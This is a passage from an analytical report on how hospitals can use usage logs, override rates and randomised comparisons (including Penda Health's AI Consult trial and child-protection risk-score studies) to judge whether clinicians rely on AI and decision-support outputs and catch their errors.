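The Seoul study also shows how badly a log can misclassify what doctors did. The log recorded 200 of the 382 alerts as overridden and the other 182 as heeded. The reviewers counted 355 overrides, so doctors had not followed the alert in at least 155 of those 182 cases. Many had deleted the order when the alert appeared and then prescribed the same thing again. Park and colleagues counted an identical order for the same patient within 48 hours as an override. The invented hospital needs a similar rule, because a doctor who rejects a recommended dose and returns to it an hour later has not caught an error.

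Logged reasons add limited information. "Will monitor" was among the most common reasons in the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed. It may be a good reason, but it describes what the doctor intends to do, and the hospital has to look for a later blood test to find out whether the monitoring happened. Several studies also found entries of "other" with no explanation.

Overrides can depend on how busy the doctor is, as well as on the patient and the alert. *A survey of factors affecting clinician acceptance of clinical decision support* (Sittig, Krall and colleagues, 2006) reports responses from 110 primary care doctors at an American health plan. Eighty per cent said they were less likely to accept an alert when they were behind schedule, and 84% said they were at least 20 minutes behind at least some of the time. These are doctors' own accounts, and only half of those invited replied.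 Still, a hospital interpreting its overrides should record how busy the clinic was, since few doctors will select "running late" as a reason even if the list offers it.

The same doctors valued the support although they did not explicitly follow most of its suggestions. An alert can influence a patient's care even when the log contains only a rejection. For example, a doctor might dismiss an alert that still reminds her of a test she had meant to order.

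### What panel openings show

Many newer tools offer several kinds of help and let the user choose what to look at, so their logs mostly record what users clicked and opened. *CAIA in Practice* (Steigerwald, Bienlein and colleagues, 2026) analyses such a log from a four-week field trial of a tool for counsellors who answer clients by email. The tool summarised each client's messages, drew a diagram of the people in the client's life, offered hypotheses about the problem and suggested what to do next. Thirty-four professional counsellors used it in 36 email exchanges with 13 trained students who played the clients.

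The log recorded 1,128 panel openings by 31 counsellors. The other three declined browser tracking. About 15% of the openings were for two ordinary tools, notes and annotations, which leaves roughly 960 openings of AI panels. Counsellors opened the suggestions for next steps most often (190 times), followed by the hypotheses (178 times).

Counsellors may not have relied most on these two features, because the researchers had asked them to explore the tool and write feedback in the notes panel. Some openings were probably a response to that request. The sequence of clicks supports this. Counsellors went from the suggestions to the notes 26 times and back 16 times, which Steigerwald and colleagues interpret as a cycle of reading and giving feedback. Otherwise, counsellors mostly opened the panels in the order they appeared on the screen, so a panel's position may explain some of its use.

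The diagram of the client's relationships accounted for 11.7% of openings, only slightly fewer than the overview of the client's situation, but 14 of the 15 comments about the diagram were negative. Counsellors complained that it gave people the wrong roles. They discovered these mistakes by opening the diagram, so opening it could be evidence of checking as easily as of reliance.

Counsellors had at least one panel open in 53% of the sessions in which they typed a reply. The study takes this as a sign that they consulted the panels as they wrote, but acknowledges that the notes panel may just have been the last thing they opened. The same could be true of any other panel.

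The tool's seventh AI feature, a generated subject line, appeared automatically above each exchange. Counsellors didn't have to click on it, so the log did not record its use. It may still have been the most widely read output in the trial, and a subject line can shape how a counsellor sees a case before they read it. The invented dosing tool has the same problem. Its recommended dose appears on the screen whether or not the doctor asks for it, so more click tracking would not show the hospital who reads it.

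### How often clinicians use drafted replies

Several American health systems and one Dutch hospital have published usage data on software that drafts replies to patients' messages. The numbers differ widely, partly because they count different things. *Poetic or Prosaic?* reports on 30 primary care physicians whose system generated 66,200 drafts between September 2023 and August 2024. The physicians were shown 21,073 drafts and used 2,264, which is 11% of the drafts they saw and 3.4% of all drafts generated. If the log had not recorded which drafts were displayed, only the 3.4% figure could have been calculated, and it is about a third of the rate at which physicians used the drafts they saw.

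Other systems had higher rates. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* describes a study of more than 55,000 patient messages, in which staff chose "Start with Draft" in 19.4% of cases where a draft appeared. In *An AI-Powered Strategy for Managing Patient Messaging Load and Reducing Burnout* (2025), 323 clinicians and support staff used an average of 38% of drafts, with clinicians at 43% and scheduling staff at 33%. These reports are recent, but their data are from 2023 and 2024, when the drafts came from much weaker models than those now available. Usage rose modestly at NYU as the prompts improved, but fell over time among the 30 primary care physicians.

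Usage logs can overstate how much clinicians use AI drafts. Lee (2025), in *Use of a Medical Communication Framework*, notes that studies usually define use as starting a reply with at least part of the draft, and calls it a poor indicator of any effect on clinicians' workload or patients' care. Under this definition, a clinician who starts from a draft and then deletes all of it still counts as having used it.

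Clinicians at a Dutch hospital often started from an AI draft but kept little of its wording. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025), 100 clinicians sent 919 replies over 16 weeks and started from the AI draft in 529 of them, or 58%. But 302 of those 529 replies had less than a 10% word match with the draft. The other 227, a quarter of all replies sent, had a match of at least 10%. The researchers suggest that some clinicians clicked on the draft by accident when they wanted a blank page. Others may have read the draft, found it wrong and deleted it, which is the safe response to a bad draft, but the log entry would be the same in both cases.

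Even the measured amount of text kept depends on the formula. The 10% threshold used BLEU-1, a score on which the 302 discarded drafts had a median overlap of 1% with the replies. On ROUGE-1, another standard score, the median for the same replies was 58%. A hospital that reports how much draft text is kept should therefore say how it measured this and read some of the drafts alongside the replies.

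In one pair from the study, for example, a patient had asked about sending in a stool sample after a norovirus infection. The draft explained that the virus can stay in the stool for up to three weeks and advised waiting until then. The clinician sent a longer reply that sympathised with the patient and advised waiting four weeks. Most of the new words were courtesies, and the medically important change was a single number, so any measure that counts words gives the courtesies far more weight.

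Clinicians edit for many reasons besides correcting errors. In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine ophthalmologists answering questions about cataract surgery edited drafts most often to fit local practice and their patients' expectations. Doctors interviewed for *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* replaced informal wording with medical terms and cut text that one of them called "too wordy and paragraphy".

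Clinicians would have written something quite different without an AI draft. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) estimates the editing needed by comparing AI drafts with expert clinicians' replies. Drafts from three small models with no special adaptation contained about 26% of what the clinicians said, and only about 7% of the drafts' content matched the clinicians' replies. Clinicians would probably edit such drafts heavily even if every statement in them were true.

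The Dutch data contain a hint of how much drafts influence the replies clinicians base on them. Replies had a median overlap of 86% with the draft when clinicians kept a substantial part of it, and 16% when they declined the draft and began with a blank page. Drafts probably shaped the replies based on them, but clinicians chose which drafts to keep and may have kept the ones that already matched what they wanted to say. The 70-point difference therefore overstates the drafts' influence by an unknown amount.

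Time is also hard to interpret. In the Dutch study, clinicians who kept much of the draft waited a median of 53 seconds before starting their reply, compared with 34 seconds for those who chose a blank page. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* also found longer reading times after drafts arrived. Clinicians may have spent the extra time checking the draft, or just reading it. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues excluded the 4% of messages where the clinician took more than ten minutes to begin, reasoning that the clinician had probably been interrupted. That is sensible for estimating a typical reply time, but in a safety study it could remove the cases in which a clinician stopped to look something up.

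### Edit rates and serious errors

The override bound also applies to drafted text, but a study of AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note, shows that it may be of little use there. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), 31 physicians in California used a scribe for 7,545 notes and reviewed 356 of the drafts for errors. They found that 19 of those drafts (5.3%) contained a mistake that could cause serious harm if left uncorrected, such as the wrong medicine dose or a diagnosis of diabetes in a patient who didn't have it.

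To correct all such mistakes, physicians would have to edit at least 5.3% of notes. They edited 85.1% of the notes for which the supplier provided editing data, so the catch rate could be anything from 0 to 100%, as in the invented hospital at 93% acceptance.

The other 143 notes, or 14.9%, went into the record as the AI had drafted them. If serious errors were as common in those drafts as in the ones the physicians reviewed, about eight of the 143 would have contained one. The number would be lower if physicians left the best drafts alone, as they may have done, but finding out would require reading the notes. Drafts of patient messages raise the same doubt. *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, in Medical Economics, reports a test with planted errors in which most physicians missed significant mistakes.

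The average share of words that a physician changed in the drafts ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. The physician at the low end may have received excellent drafts or barely read them, and the one at the high end may have disliked the style.

The editing data were also incomplete. The supplier calculated the figures, and because of technical problems Taylor and colleagues received them for only 960 individual notes, about one in eight. They received none for dermatology, endocrinology, or obstetrics and gynaecology. A hospital that plans to use a supplier's log as safety evidence should specify in the contract which events it will receive, for which cases, and in what form.

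### Entries that mislead

Usage logs can record an acceptance when the doctor made little or no decision. If a tool fills in the recommended dose automatically, a doctor accepts it by doing nothing, and the log entry is the same whether she considered the dose or never noticed it. Sittig and colleagues list design features that might raise the acceptance of suggestions, including presetting the choice to "order" and disabling the escape key. The acceptance rate therefore depends partly on the screen's design. The log should at least distinguish a dose that the doctor confirmed from one that she left in place.

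Requiring a click doesn't guarantee that users think about an alert, because clicking can become automatic. Doctors who dismiss a particular warning within a second almost every time can't be reading it afresh, though they may recognise it and know that it seldom matters. The alerts in the Seoul emergency department required no response, so nobody could tell from the log whether a doctor had considered an alert or overlooked it. Park and colleagues could not decide whether six of the responses were appropriate, and they attribute this to the lack of recorded reasons.

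If doctors must give a reason for every override, one in a hurry will choose whichever option lets her continue soonest, and the hospital will record reasons that doctors didn't mean. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (Xie, Liu and He, 2026) lists low-value fields among the burdens that digital systems place on nurses. It would be better to ask for a reason in a small random sample of overrides and have a pharmacist discuss them with the doctors.

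Xie and colleagues also mention repeated logins, which give busy staff a reason to keep working in a colleague's open session. If a trainee at the invented hospital prescribes under a consultant's name all night, the log will record the trainee's acceptances as the consultant's, and a comparison of senior and junior doctors will be wrong for both. The overall override rate is unaffected, so the hospital could still use it to test the assumption for all doctors together.

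Late documentation distorts the order of events in usage logs. In an emergency, a doctor may tell a nurse what dose to give at 2.10 a.m. and enter the prescription at 4 a.m., when the patient is stable. If the tool then suggests the dose the patient has already received, the doctor may accept it in three seconds. This looks like careless clicking, but the tool did not influence the dose. The hospital can identify many of these cases by comparing the prescription time with the time the nurse recorded giving the drug.

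### Work that happens outside the tool

A tool's log records only what users do inside the tool. *For the record*, a review of AI scribes in dentistry and other healthcare, describes a comparison in which most products required the clinician to copy the draft and paste it into the patient's record. Any corrections made after pasting happen in a different system, so the scribe's log would show an unedited draft even if the clinician rewrote half of it. To detect those corrections, the hospital has to compare the draft with the final note.

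A dosing tool's log can't record doctors' use of other software, such as personal chatbots. In interviews for *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, primary care doctors in the United States and the Netherlands talked about using language models for messages. If a doctor at the invented hospital asks a chatbot on her phone about a dose, gets the answer 60 mg, and overrides the tool's 40 mg, the override looks like independent clinical judgement in the log, even though she relied on a different AI system whose errors the hospital has never estimated.

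The log is least useful when the tool should have produced a warning and didn't. Doctors can't override a warning that never appeared, so these failures leave no overrides to count. They can also be the more dangerous kind, as they were in Lyell's prescribing experiment. Omissions from drafted text pose a similar problem. *For the record* points out that they are particularly hard to notice because the reader has to recognise that something is absent. The invented hospital should log every prescription that the tool processed, including those with no warning, so that pharmacists can count the cases without warnings and draw a sample from them.

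### Averages that hide the dangerous cases

The overall override rate can look reassuring despite a serious failure in one part of the hospital. Suppose the invented tool makes 80,000 recommendations by day and 20,000 by night. Doctors override 3.6% by day and 0.5% by night, for a total of 2,980, or about 3%. This is above the required 1.9%, so the hospital-wide figure doesn't refute the assumption.

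The safety analysis assumes that doctors catch 95% of dangerous recommendations, both by day and by night. If 2% of recommendations are dangerous at night as well, the night figures contradict this assumption. There would be 400 dangerous recommendations at night, and night doctors made only 100 overrides, so they could have caught at most 25%.

The hospital can repeat this calculation for each ward, drug or type of error, as long as it knows how often the tool is wrong in each group. This is hardest for drugs the tool rarely recommends. If it recommends a drug 50 times a year and 2% of those doses are dangerous, there will be about one dangerous dose a year, and the override rate can't show whether anyone will catch it. The only practical option is to read the individual cases, starting with the drugs for which an error would do the most harm.

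### What happens when staff are judged on the number

People change their behavior once a log affects their appraisal. Suppose the invented hospital learns that it needs an override rate of at least 1.9% and makes this a target for every doctor. A doctor with 80 recommendations in a shift can meet it by changing two safe doses from 40 mg to 41 mg, which gives her an override rate of 2.5% even if she catches no dangerous doses. A rate above 1.9% is then mainly evidence that doctors know about the target, although a low rate was good evidence before the target existed that they weren't catching errors.

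A target for acceptance does damage in the opposite way. Managers may favour one because they have paid for the tool and want it used, or because they believe its advice is good. The health plan that Sittig and colleagues surveyed was trying to promote the acceptance of safety alerts, among other practices. If the invented hospital rewarded acceptance, some doctors would follow recommendations they doubted, which harms patients. Others would accept a recommendation in the tool and correct the dose elsewhere, which breaks the condition that the log includes all corrections.

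Taylor and colleagues propose tracking the share of AI-drafted notes that physicians leave unedited, as an early sign that they are becoming less vigilant. This seems reasonable, but the measure would stop working if physicians were told to keep their own share low, because they could do so with trivial edits such as deleting a comma.

The invented hospital can reduce these pressures by keeping individual doctors' figures out of appraisals and reporting results by ward and shift. It should also avoid announcing a threshold that doctors can reach with trivial changes. A measure that counts only changes large enough to make a dangerous dose safe would be harder to game, although a determined doctor could still replace one safe dose with another.

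### Privacy and people who opt out

A log detailed enough to be useful also records in detail how named people work. In the counselling trial, the researchers obtained informed consent, anonymised the data and ran the tracking software on their own premises, in keeping with European data protection rules. Even with these protections, three of the 34 counsellors refused browser tracking.

If a hospital fully anonymizes its usage logs by removing every link to the doctor, the shift and the patient, it can no longer compare nights with days or ask a pharmacist to review a suspicious case. Replacing names with codes, and letting only a small review team see the key, would keep these safety checks possible. The logs should probably still leave out doctors' use of personal chatbots, because recording it would require monitoring their own phones. An anonymous survey would be far less intrusive.

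If some doctors refuse to be tracked, the override log gives a weaker limit on the catch rate, but the limit can still be useful. Suppose the doctors who opt out handle 9% of recommendations, and the log shows that the rest accept 99% of theirs. The tracked doctors received 91,000 recommendations, 1,820 of them dangerous, and overrode 910. The others received 180 dangerous recommendations, and the hospital has to allow for the possibility that they caught all of them. The overall catch rate is then at most (910 + 180) / 2,000, or 54.5%, compared with 50% if every doctor were tracked. That is still far below the assumed 95%. If the doctors who opted out handled half of the recommendations, the limit would be 75%, and at about 90%, the hospital could no longer use the log to refute the assumption.

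## Comparing decisions made with and without the tool's output

In the invented hospital's log, doctors prescribed the recommended dose in 93% of cases, but many of them would have chosen that dose anyway. To find out how many, the hospital needs to know what doctors prescribe in similar cases when they can't see the recommendation.

### Supplying the missing decision

The hospital can't find out what a doctor who saw the recommendation would have prescribed for that patient without it. But if it hides the recommendation in a random half of cases, the two halves will contain much the same mix of patients, drugs and doctors. The decisions in the hidden half then show what doctors would have done, on average, in the other half without the recommendation. For the hidden cases, the tool has to run in shadow mode, recording a dose without displaying it, so that the hospital can compare it with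 the doctor's dose.

Suppose the invented hospital does this and finds that doctors' doses match the tool's in 93% of cases when the tool displays its dose and 85% in shadow mode. The display accounts for the 8-point gap, but this is a net figure. Some doctors changed to the tool's dose after seeing it. Others may have moved away from it, perhaps because seeing the dose made them think again. So:

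93% = 85% + moved towards − moved away

moved towards − moved away = 8%

The share that moved away can't be less than zero, so the display moved at least 8% of decisions towards the tool's dose. It moved at most 15%, because a decision can move towards the tool's dose only if it would otherwise have differed from it, and only 15% of decisions differ in shadow mode. The range is equivalent to between 8,000 and 15,000 of the hospital's 100,000 prescriptions a year.

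The true figure is probably closer to 8%. It would be 15% only if another 7% of decisions had moved away from the dose on the screen, meaning that every doctor who rejected that dose would otherwise have chosen it.

The same calculation applies to the bail hearings in Dane County, where showing the recommendation raised agreement from 69.9% to 75.5%. Between 5.6% and 30.1% of decisions moved towards the recommendation. This range is much wider because the judge disagreed with the recommendation so often. The 5.6-point gap is also uncertain because of chance variation. Ben-Michael and colleagues give it a standard error of 2.0, so the true gap could plausibly be from about 2 to 10 points.

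The hospital can compare how often doctors open the kidney results in the two halves to look for skipped checks, which comparing doses can't reveal.

The overall gap also combines good and bad influence. Suppose pharmacists identify the dangerous recommendations in both halves, and doctors prescribe the dangerous dose in 40% of these cases when they see the recommendation and 10% when they don't. If doctors saw 2,000 dangerous recommendations a year, 800 patients would receive the dangerous dose, and at least 600 of them would not have received it without the tool. To judge whether the tool does more harm than good, the hospital would also have to count the other dangerous doses that doctors prescribed in the hidden half, some of which the tool might have prevented.

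### Six ways to get a comparison

Random withholding is the strongest design, but a hospital can't always use it. The table lists the main options from strongest to weakest.

| Design | What it identifies | Main bias | When it is ethical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random withholding by case | The effect of seeing the output, among doctors who are used to the tool | Doctors apply what they learned from aided cases to unaided ones | Nobody knows yet whether the output helps, and patients in hidden cases get the usual care |
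| Random access by user | The effect of having the tool | Colleagues share what they learn, and the two groups of users may differ by chance | The same conditions apply, and users know about the comparison |
| Staggered introduction | The effect of having the tool on the wards that start earlier | Wards may be changing for other reasons | The hospital can't launch everywhere at once |
| Score cut-off | The effect of a warning on patients near the cut-off | Staff may adjust the inputs to get or avoid a warning | There is a good clinical reason for the cut-off |
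| Outage | The effect of losing the tool for a while | Outages coincide with other problems | Nobody causes or prolongs the outage |
| Before and after | The change since launch, whatever caused it | Anything else that changed at the same time | Nearly always, since patients lose nothing they had |

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a simple way of randomly withholding a tool's output, used in Dane County. A court employee numbered cases in the order they arrived. Staff calculated risk scores for every case but gave the judge the printout only if the case number was even. Nobody else knew the upcoming numbers, so prosecutors couldn't time a charge to get a score or avoid one.

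The trial also shows why it is worth recording the recommendations hidden from the judge. The judge released people on a signature in 705 of 943 cases without the scores and 705 of 948 with them, so the totals alone could suggest that the advice had no effect. Ben-Michael and colleagues compared each decision with the formula's recommendation, using a slightly updated version of the data. When the formula recommended cash bail, the judge required it in 43% of cases without seeing the recommendation and 52% after seeing it. When the formula recommended release on a signature, the judge required cash in 15% of cases without seeing the recommendation and 11% after seeing it. The advice made some decisions harsher and others more lenient, and the two effects cancelled out in the totals.

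A hospital that withholds warnings must tell doctors which cases the tool isn't covering. Otherwise they may take a blank screen to mean the tool found no problem, as the students in Lyell's prescribing experiment seem to have done. But a doctor who knows the tool isn't covering a case may check it more carefully than she would if the hospital had never bought the tool.

Switching the tool on and off for the same doctor is sometimes impractical. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomised clinicians instead of patients, because clinicians could not realistically alternate between working with and without the tool without its influence carrying over. But the number of clinicians then limits the precision of the result. If a hospital gave the tool to 20 doctors and withheld it from another 20, one group might happen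 to contain more cautious prescribers, and collecting thousands more prescriptions from the same 40 doctors would not correct the imbalance.

In a staggered introduction, the wards still waiting for the tool show what would have happened without it. If agreement rises from 85% to 93% on the wards that start in March and from 85% to 87% on those still waiting, about 2 of the 8 points probably reflect something else, such as a new prescribing guideline. The hospital should choose the order by lottery, because if the wards with the keenest staff go first, the staff's enthusiasm will be part of the measured effect.

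A cut-off can provide a comparison without a planned experiment. If the tool warns doctors whenever a patient's kidney function falls below 30 on the usual scale, patients at 29 and 31 are nearly identical apart from the warning. However, this comparison identifies the warning's effect only at the cut-off, a weakness Grimon and Mills (2025) point out in *Better Together?*, their study of a child-protection tool. The result may not apply to a patient whose kidney function is 10, for whom the warning matters more but the doctor is also more likely to notice the problem without it.

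Outages are useful mainly as a check on other evidence. In the child-protection trial, workers tried to look up a score but found it temporarily unavailable for 11% of the children whose scores they were supposed to see. These children fared about as well as those in the comparison group, as one would expect if the benefit came from seeing the score. A hospital outage is harder to interpret, because it may also cut off access to laboratory results. Doctors may also have lost some skill after years of using the tool, and so could do worse during an outage than they did before they had it.

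Before-and-after comparisons can show large changes that may not all be due to the tool. Penda Health, a Kenyan clinic chain, introduced a system of rule-based reminders in 2019–2020. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) reports that adherence to guidelines at Penda rose from the national baseline of 40% to over 90% within a year. Penda was also running other quality programmes at the time, so nobody can say how much of the rise was due to the reminders. Even so, the invented hospital should run its tool in shadow mode for a few weeks before launch. This requires few resources, and the hospital can't go back after launch to measure how often doctors agreed with the tool before they had seen its output.

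### Red alerts at Penda Health

Penda's newer tool, AI Consult, provides one of the most detailed comparisons in routine care. Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. Each time a clinician finishes a field in the patient's record, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, the tool sends the notes so far to GPT-4o, a language model. It then displays one of three results:

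- **Green:** a tick, meaning that the model has no concerns.
- **Yellow:** a bell for a moderate concern, which the clinician can open or ignore.
- **Red:** a pop-up for a safety-critical problem, which the clinician must acknowledge before continuing but can then leave unresolved.

Between 30 January and 18 April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a random half of the clinicians in each of 15 Nairobi clinics. The study covers 57 clinicians with the tool and 49 without it, for whom the tool ran in shadow mode. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits in total, but the two groups in their table, 20,589 and 18,990, add up to 39,579.

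Penda's main measure of use was "left in red", the share of visits in which the last alert in any category was red. If a clinician fixes the problem, the tool runs again and the alert will probably turn yellow or green. Shadow mode made it possible to calculate the same figure for clinicians who never saw an alert.

At first, 35–40% of visits in both groups ended in red. Clinicians whose screens were supposed to make them acknowledge each red alert left problems unresolved about as often as colleagues who saw none. Without the comparison group, Penda might have credited the tool for the more than 60% of visits that did not end in red.

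The rate couldn't show why the alerts had so little effect. Clinicians might have missed them, clicked through without reading them, or read them and disagreed. Penda's staff shadowed clinicians at every clinic and found that the tool was responding too slowly. Response times had risen sharply because so many clinicians were using it at once, which had not happened in testing. Penda also learned that some clinicians wrote their notes later, so a patient might have gone to collect the medicines before the tool could flag a problem with them. Early in the study, some red alerts did not appear reliably.

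Penda rewrote the software so that responses took less than three seconds on average, and it coached clinicians to write notes during the visit. Respected colleagues in each clinic explained the tool's strengths and limits. Managers also told clinicians their left-in-red rates and how they ranked against their peers. The left-in-red rate then fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among those without it. This difference measures the combined effect of the tool and the coaching, because the comparison group had neither.

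To find out whether care had improved, 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which group each visit came from. In the first period, up to the end of February, treatment errors were 4.3% less common in the group with the tool, which could be due to chance. In the main period, from March, they were 12.7% less common (95% confidence interval 6.8% to 18.3%), or one fewer visit with a treatment error in every 14. Visits also took longer with the tool, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it, and busy clinics may not have the extra time.

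Korom and colleagues credit coaching for much of the improvement between the two periods. That is plausible, but the two periods' confidence intervals overlap, and the software had also become faster. The reduction in test-ordering errors shrank from 13.8% in the first period to 10.3% in the main one.

The study also illustrates the ethical problem with withholding the tool's output. A young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat saw a clinician who didn't have the tool, and later died. The tool, running in shadow mode, had raised several red alerts that the clinician couldn't see. An infant with low oxygen died in the group that had the tool, during the early weeks when the alerts were unreliable. The reviewers judged that both deaths might have been preventable if clinicians had seen and followed the alerts.

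Penda didn't know that the alerts would reduce errors until it ran the comparison. The hypothetical hospital could lower the risk by always showing warnings about potentially fatal doses and withholding only the others. But it would then have to use a simulation to test how much doctors rely on the warnings it always shows.

### How far to trust "left in red"

The same model raises each alert and decides whether the clinician has resolved it. A clinician can therefore clear an alert either by changing the treatment or by adding a sentence to the notes. The reduction in treatment errors was 12.7% in the physicians' ratings, but 21.5% when Korom and colleagues had GPT-4.1, a related model, rate the visits. They acknowledge that clinicians who work with a language model's feedback may have learned to write notes that language models rate highly.

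The physicians' ratings provide some independent support for the alerts. Physicians found treatment errors in 68% of visits where the treatment alert was left in red, 54% of those left in yellow and 34% of those left in green. Red alerts therefore identify worse care, although errors were still common in green visits. For the choice of tests, the error rate was about 30% whatever the colour. Physicians also judged care from the written notes, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer ones, so part of the measured improvement may be better record-keeping.

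Ranking clinicians on the measure creates the same kind of pressure that distorts override targets. By the end of the study, at least a tenth of the clinicians with the tool left no visits in red. They may have fixed every real problem or followed some mistaken alerts. One clinician complained that the tool flagged injections as red even after the notes recorded that the patient was vomiting everything. Leaving that alert in red would be correct but would worsen the clinician's ranking.

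The measure's most important limit for a safety argument is that it treats every red alert as correct. A clinic where everyone followed every alert, including the wrong ones, would get an excellent score. The measure can therefore support the assumption that users act on good advice, but not the assumption that they catch bad advice.

OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, had an interest in the result. In *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025), the company says it funded the study, collaborated on the analysis and advised on the tool's development. It also selected the physicians who rated the visits. Random assignment and blind rating limit how much OpenAI's involvement could have affected the finding on errors. The researchers published their analysis code, but privacy rules prevented them from releasing the data. A later randomised trial at Penda by Agweyu and colleagues found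 no significant difference in how often treatment failed.

### Risk scores in child protection

A trial in Colorado shows that an output can influence decisions even when users don't follow it. Each weekday morning, teams of about five social workers in one large county decide which reports of suspected child abuse or neglect to investigate. They have only minutes for each family and investigate about 30% of reports. Grimon and Mills tested a tool that gives each child a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the authorities will remove the child from home within two years. It calculates the score mainly from the family's past contact with the agency and doesn't use the new allegation.

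From November 2020 to March 2022, the tool displayed scores for a random half of households. The groups with and without scores included 4,681 children in total. Workers could ignore the scores, but recorded them in at least 73% of the decisions where scores were available.

Scores had almost no effect on how many families the teams investigated. With or without the scores, teams were not much more likely to investigate high-scoring children than low-scoring ones, so measuring agreement between scores and decisions would have suggested that workers barely used the tool. Yet children in the group with scores later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, or 0.034 fewer per child from an average of 0.166. A combined index of hospital visits associated with maltreatment was also 0.05 standard deviations lower in that group.

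With the scores, teams investigated more of the children who later turned out to be at risk and fewer of those who were doing well. Grimon and Mills propose that the score summarised the family's history, which left workers free to concentrate on the new allegation and what had changed at home. The workers' discussion notes fit this explanation.

The statistical evidence for the benefit is fairly weak. If the tool had no effect, a difference in the index at least as large as the one observed would arise by chance about 5% of the time (p = 0.046). For injuries alone, the figure is about 7% (p = 0.068). A 21% fall in injuries is also surprisingly large for a tool that left the number of investigations unchanged.

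Workers in another county responded differently to a similar tool. In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026) randomised access to risk scores for 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County. Access led to more foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk and made little difference for the others. Since reliance on similar tools differed even within one profession, the invented hospital has good reason not to borrow another hospital's figures.

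The Colorado trial also shows why the unit of randomisation matters. Grimon and Mills assigned whole households, so a family stayed in its original group if it was reported again. If they had randomised each report separately, most families with several reports would eventually have had a score on file. The invented hospital would have the same problem if it randomised each prescription. A doctor who isn't shown a recommendation may find an earlier one on the patient's chart, so the hospital should assign each patient to one group for the whole stay.

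### Learning and spillover

Comparisons become less reliable when the tool also influences decisions made without it. This happens through learning, when users apply what they learned from the tool to cases where they don't have it, or through spillover, when they pass those lessons on to colleagues who never had the tool.

Penda's data show quite clearly that clinicians learned to avoid some mistakes before the tool could point them out. Over the study, the share of visits in which the tool's first alert was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool, while it stayed at 45–50% among the others. Because Penda had randomised clinicians, the measured effect of the tool included this improvement. If Penda had instead hidden the alerts in randomly chosen visits, the same clinicians would have avoided these mistakes in those visits too, and the comparison would have left out that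 part of the benefit.

The evidence of spillover at Penda is anecdotal. One clinician reported that better notes had a "ripple effect on non users of AI" in the clinic. Agweyu and colleagues also could not prevent clinicians in the same building from discussing cases, and they expect that any such discussions made the two groups look more alike. Both learning and spillover usually make the measured effect too small.

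In Colorado, the same workers handled cases with and without scores, so learning could have affected the comparison group there too. Grimon and Mills looked for this by splitting the trial into four periods. If workers had been learning from the scores, the difference between the groups should have shrunk gradually. Instead, the difference was similar in the first three periods and disappeared in the last, possibly because the data ended too soon for those children's hospital visits to appear. Grimon and Mills also checked whether families without scores fared worse on days when many other families had scores, which would suggest that the scores had diverted attention from families without them. They found no sign of this, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule it out.

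The comparison can understate reliance if users learn what the tool usually recommends. Suppose the hypothetical hospital repeats its comparison after a year and finds that doctors match the tool's dose in 93% of cases where it is displayed and 90% of cases where it is hidden. The gap may have shrunk from 8 percentage points to 3 because doctors have learned the tool's usual doses and now prescribe them from memory, rather than because they rely on it less. If the tool's dose for some drug is wrong, doctors who have learned that dose will also prescribe it in hidden cases, and the comparison will count it as their own independent mistake.

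The hospital can detect whether doctors are learning from the tool if it measured agreement in shadow mode before launch, when they couldn't see the tool's output. A rise from 85% before launch to 90% in the hidden cases would suggest that they had learned from it, although a new guideline or a change of staff could have the same effect. Keeping the tool off a few randomly chosen wards for the first year would help to separate these explanations, provided that doctors don't rotate between wards. If agreement rises in the hidden cases but stays at 85% on the wards without the tool, the doctors probably learned the doses from it.

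## Finding out whether users catch wrong outputs

Comparing decisions made with and without the tool's output shows how much the output influences doctors on average. At the hypothetical hospital, 98% of recommendations are safe, so this average mostly describes how doctors respond to good advice. The safety claim is about the other 2%, and evaluators have to identify those recommendations before they can count how many of them doctors caught.

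### Why patient outcomes mislead

Dangerous recommendations are rare, the log doesn't mark them, and for some decisions even experts disagree about the right answer. Reports of patient harm can't be used to calculate how often doctors catch these recommendations. Suppose doctors at the invented hospital catch 1,900 of the year's 2,000 dangerous recommendations. The other 100 reach patients, and 30 of those patients suffer harm that staff notice and report. The incident file then contains 30 wrong doses, all of which doctors accepted. It contains none of the 1,900 catches, because those patients never received the dangerous dose. A catch rate calculated from the file would be zero, although the true rate is 95%.

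Researchers call it the problem of selective labels when the outcome that would show whether a decision was right appears after some decisions but not others. It is common in child protection, where an agency learns what an investigation would find only if it investigates. Suppose 60% of one social worker's investigations uncover a serious problem, compared with 40% of her colleague's. She looks like the better judge, but she may be investigating only the most obvious cases. If so, she is leaving other children in danger, and the agency will never see those mistakes in its figures.

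The hospital therefore has to compare recommendations with a reference answer, whether or not the doctor followed them. It can get wrong recommendations to study from three sources:

| Source | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Expert review of live cases | The errors, doctors and working conditions are real | Experts have to read many safe cases to find a few wrong ones |
| A fault that occurs by accident | It can produce many wrong outputs that nobody expects | Nobody controls which cases it affects |
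| Errors planted in a simulation | Researchers know in advance which outputs are wrong | Doctors know that no patient is at risk |

### How many wrong outputs a test needs

If doctors catch a share *c* of wrong outputs, the probability that they catch all of *n* independent ones is *c* to the power *n*. For a catch rate of 95%:

0.95⁵⁸ = 0.051

0.95⁵⁹ = 0.048

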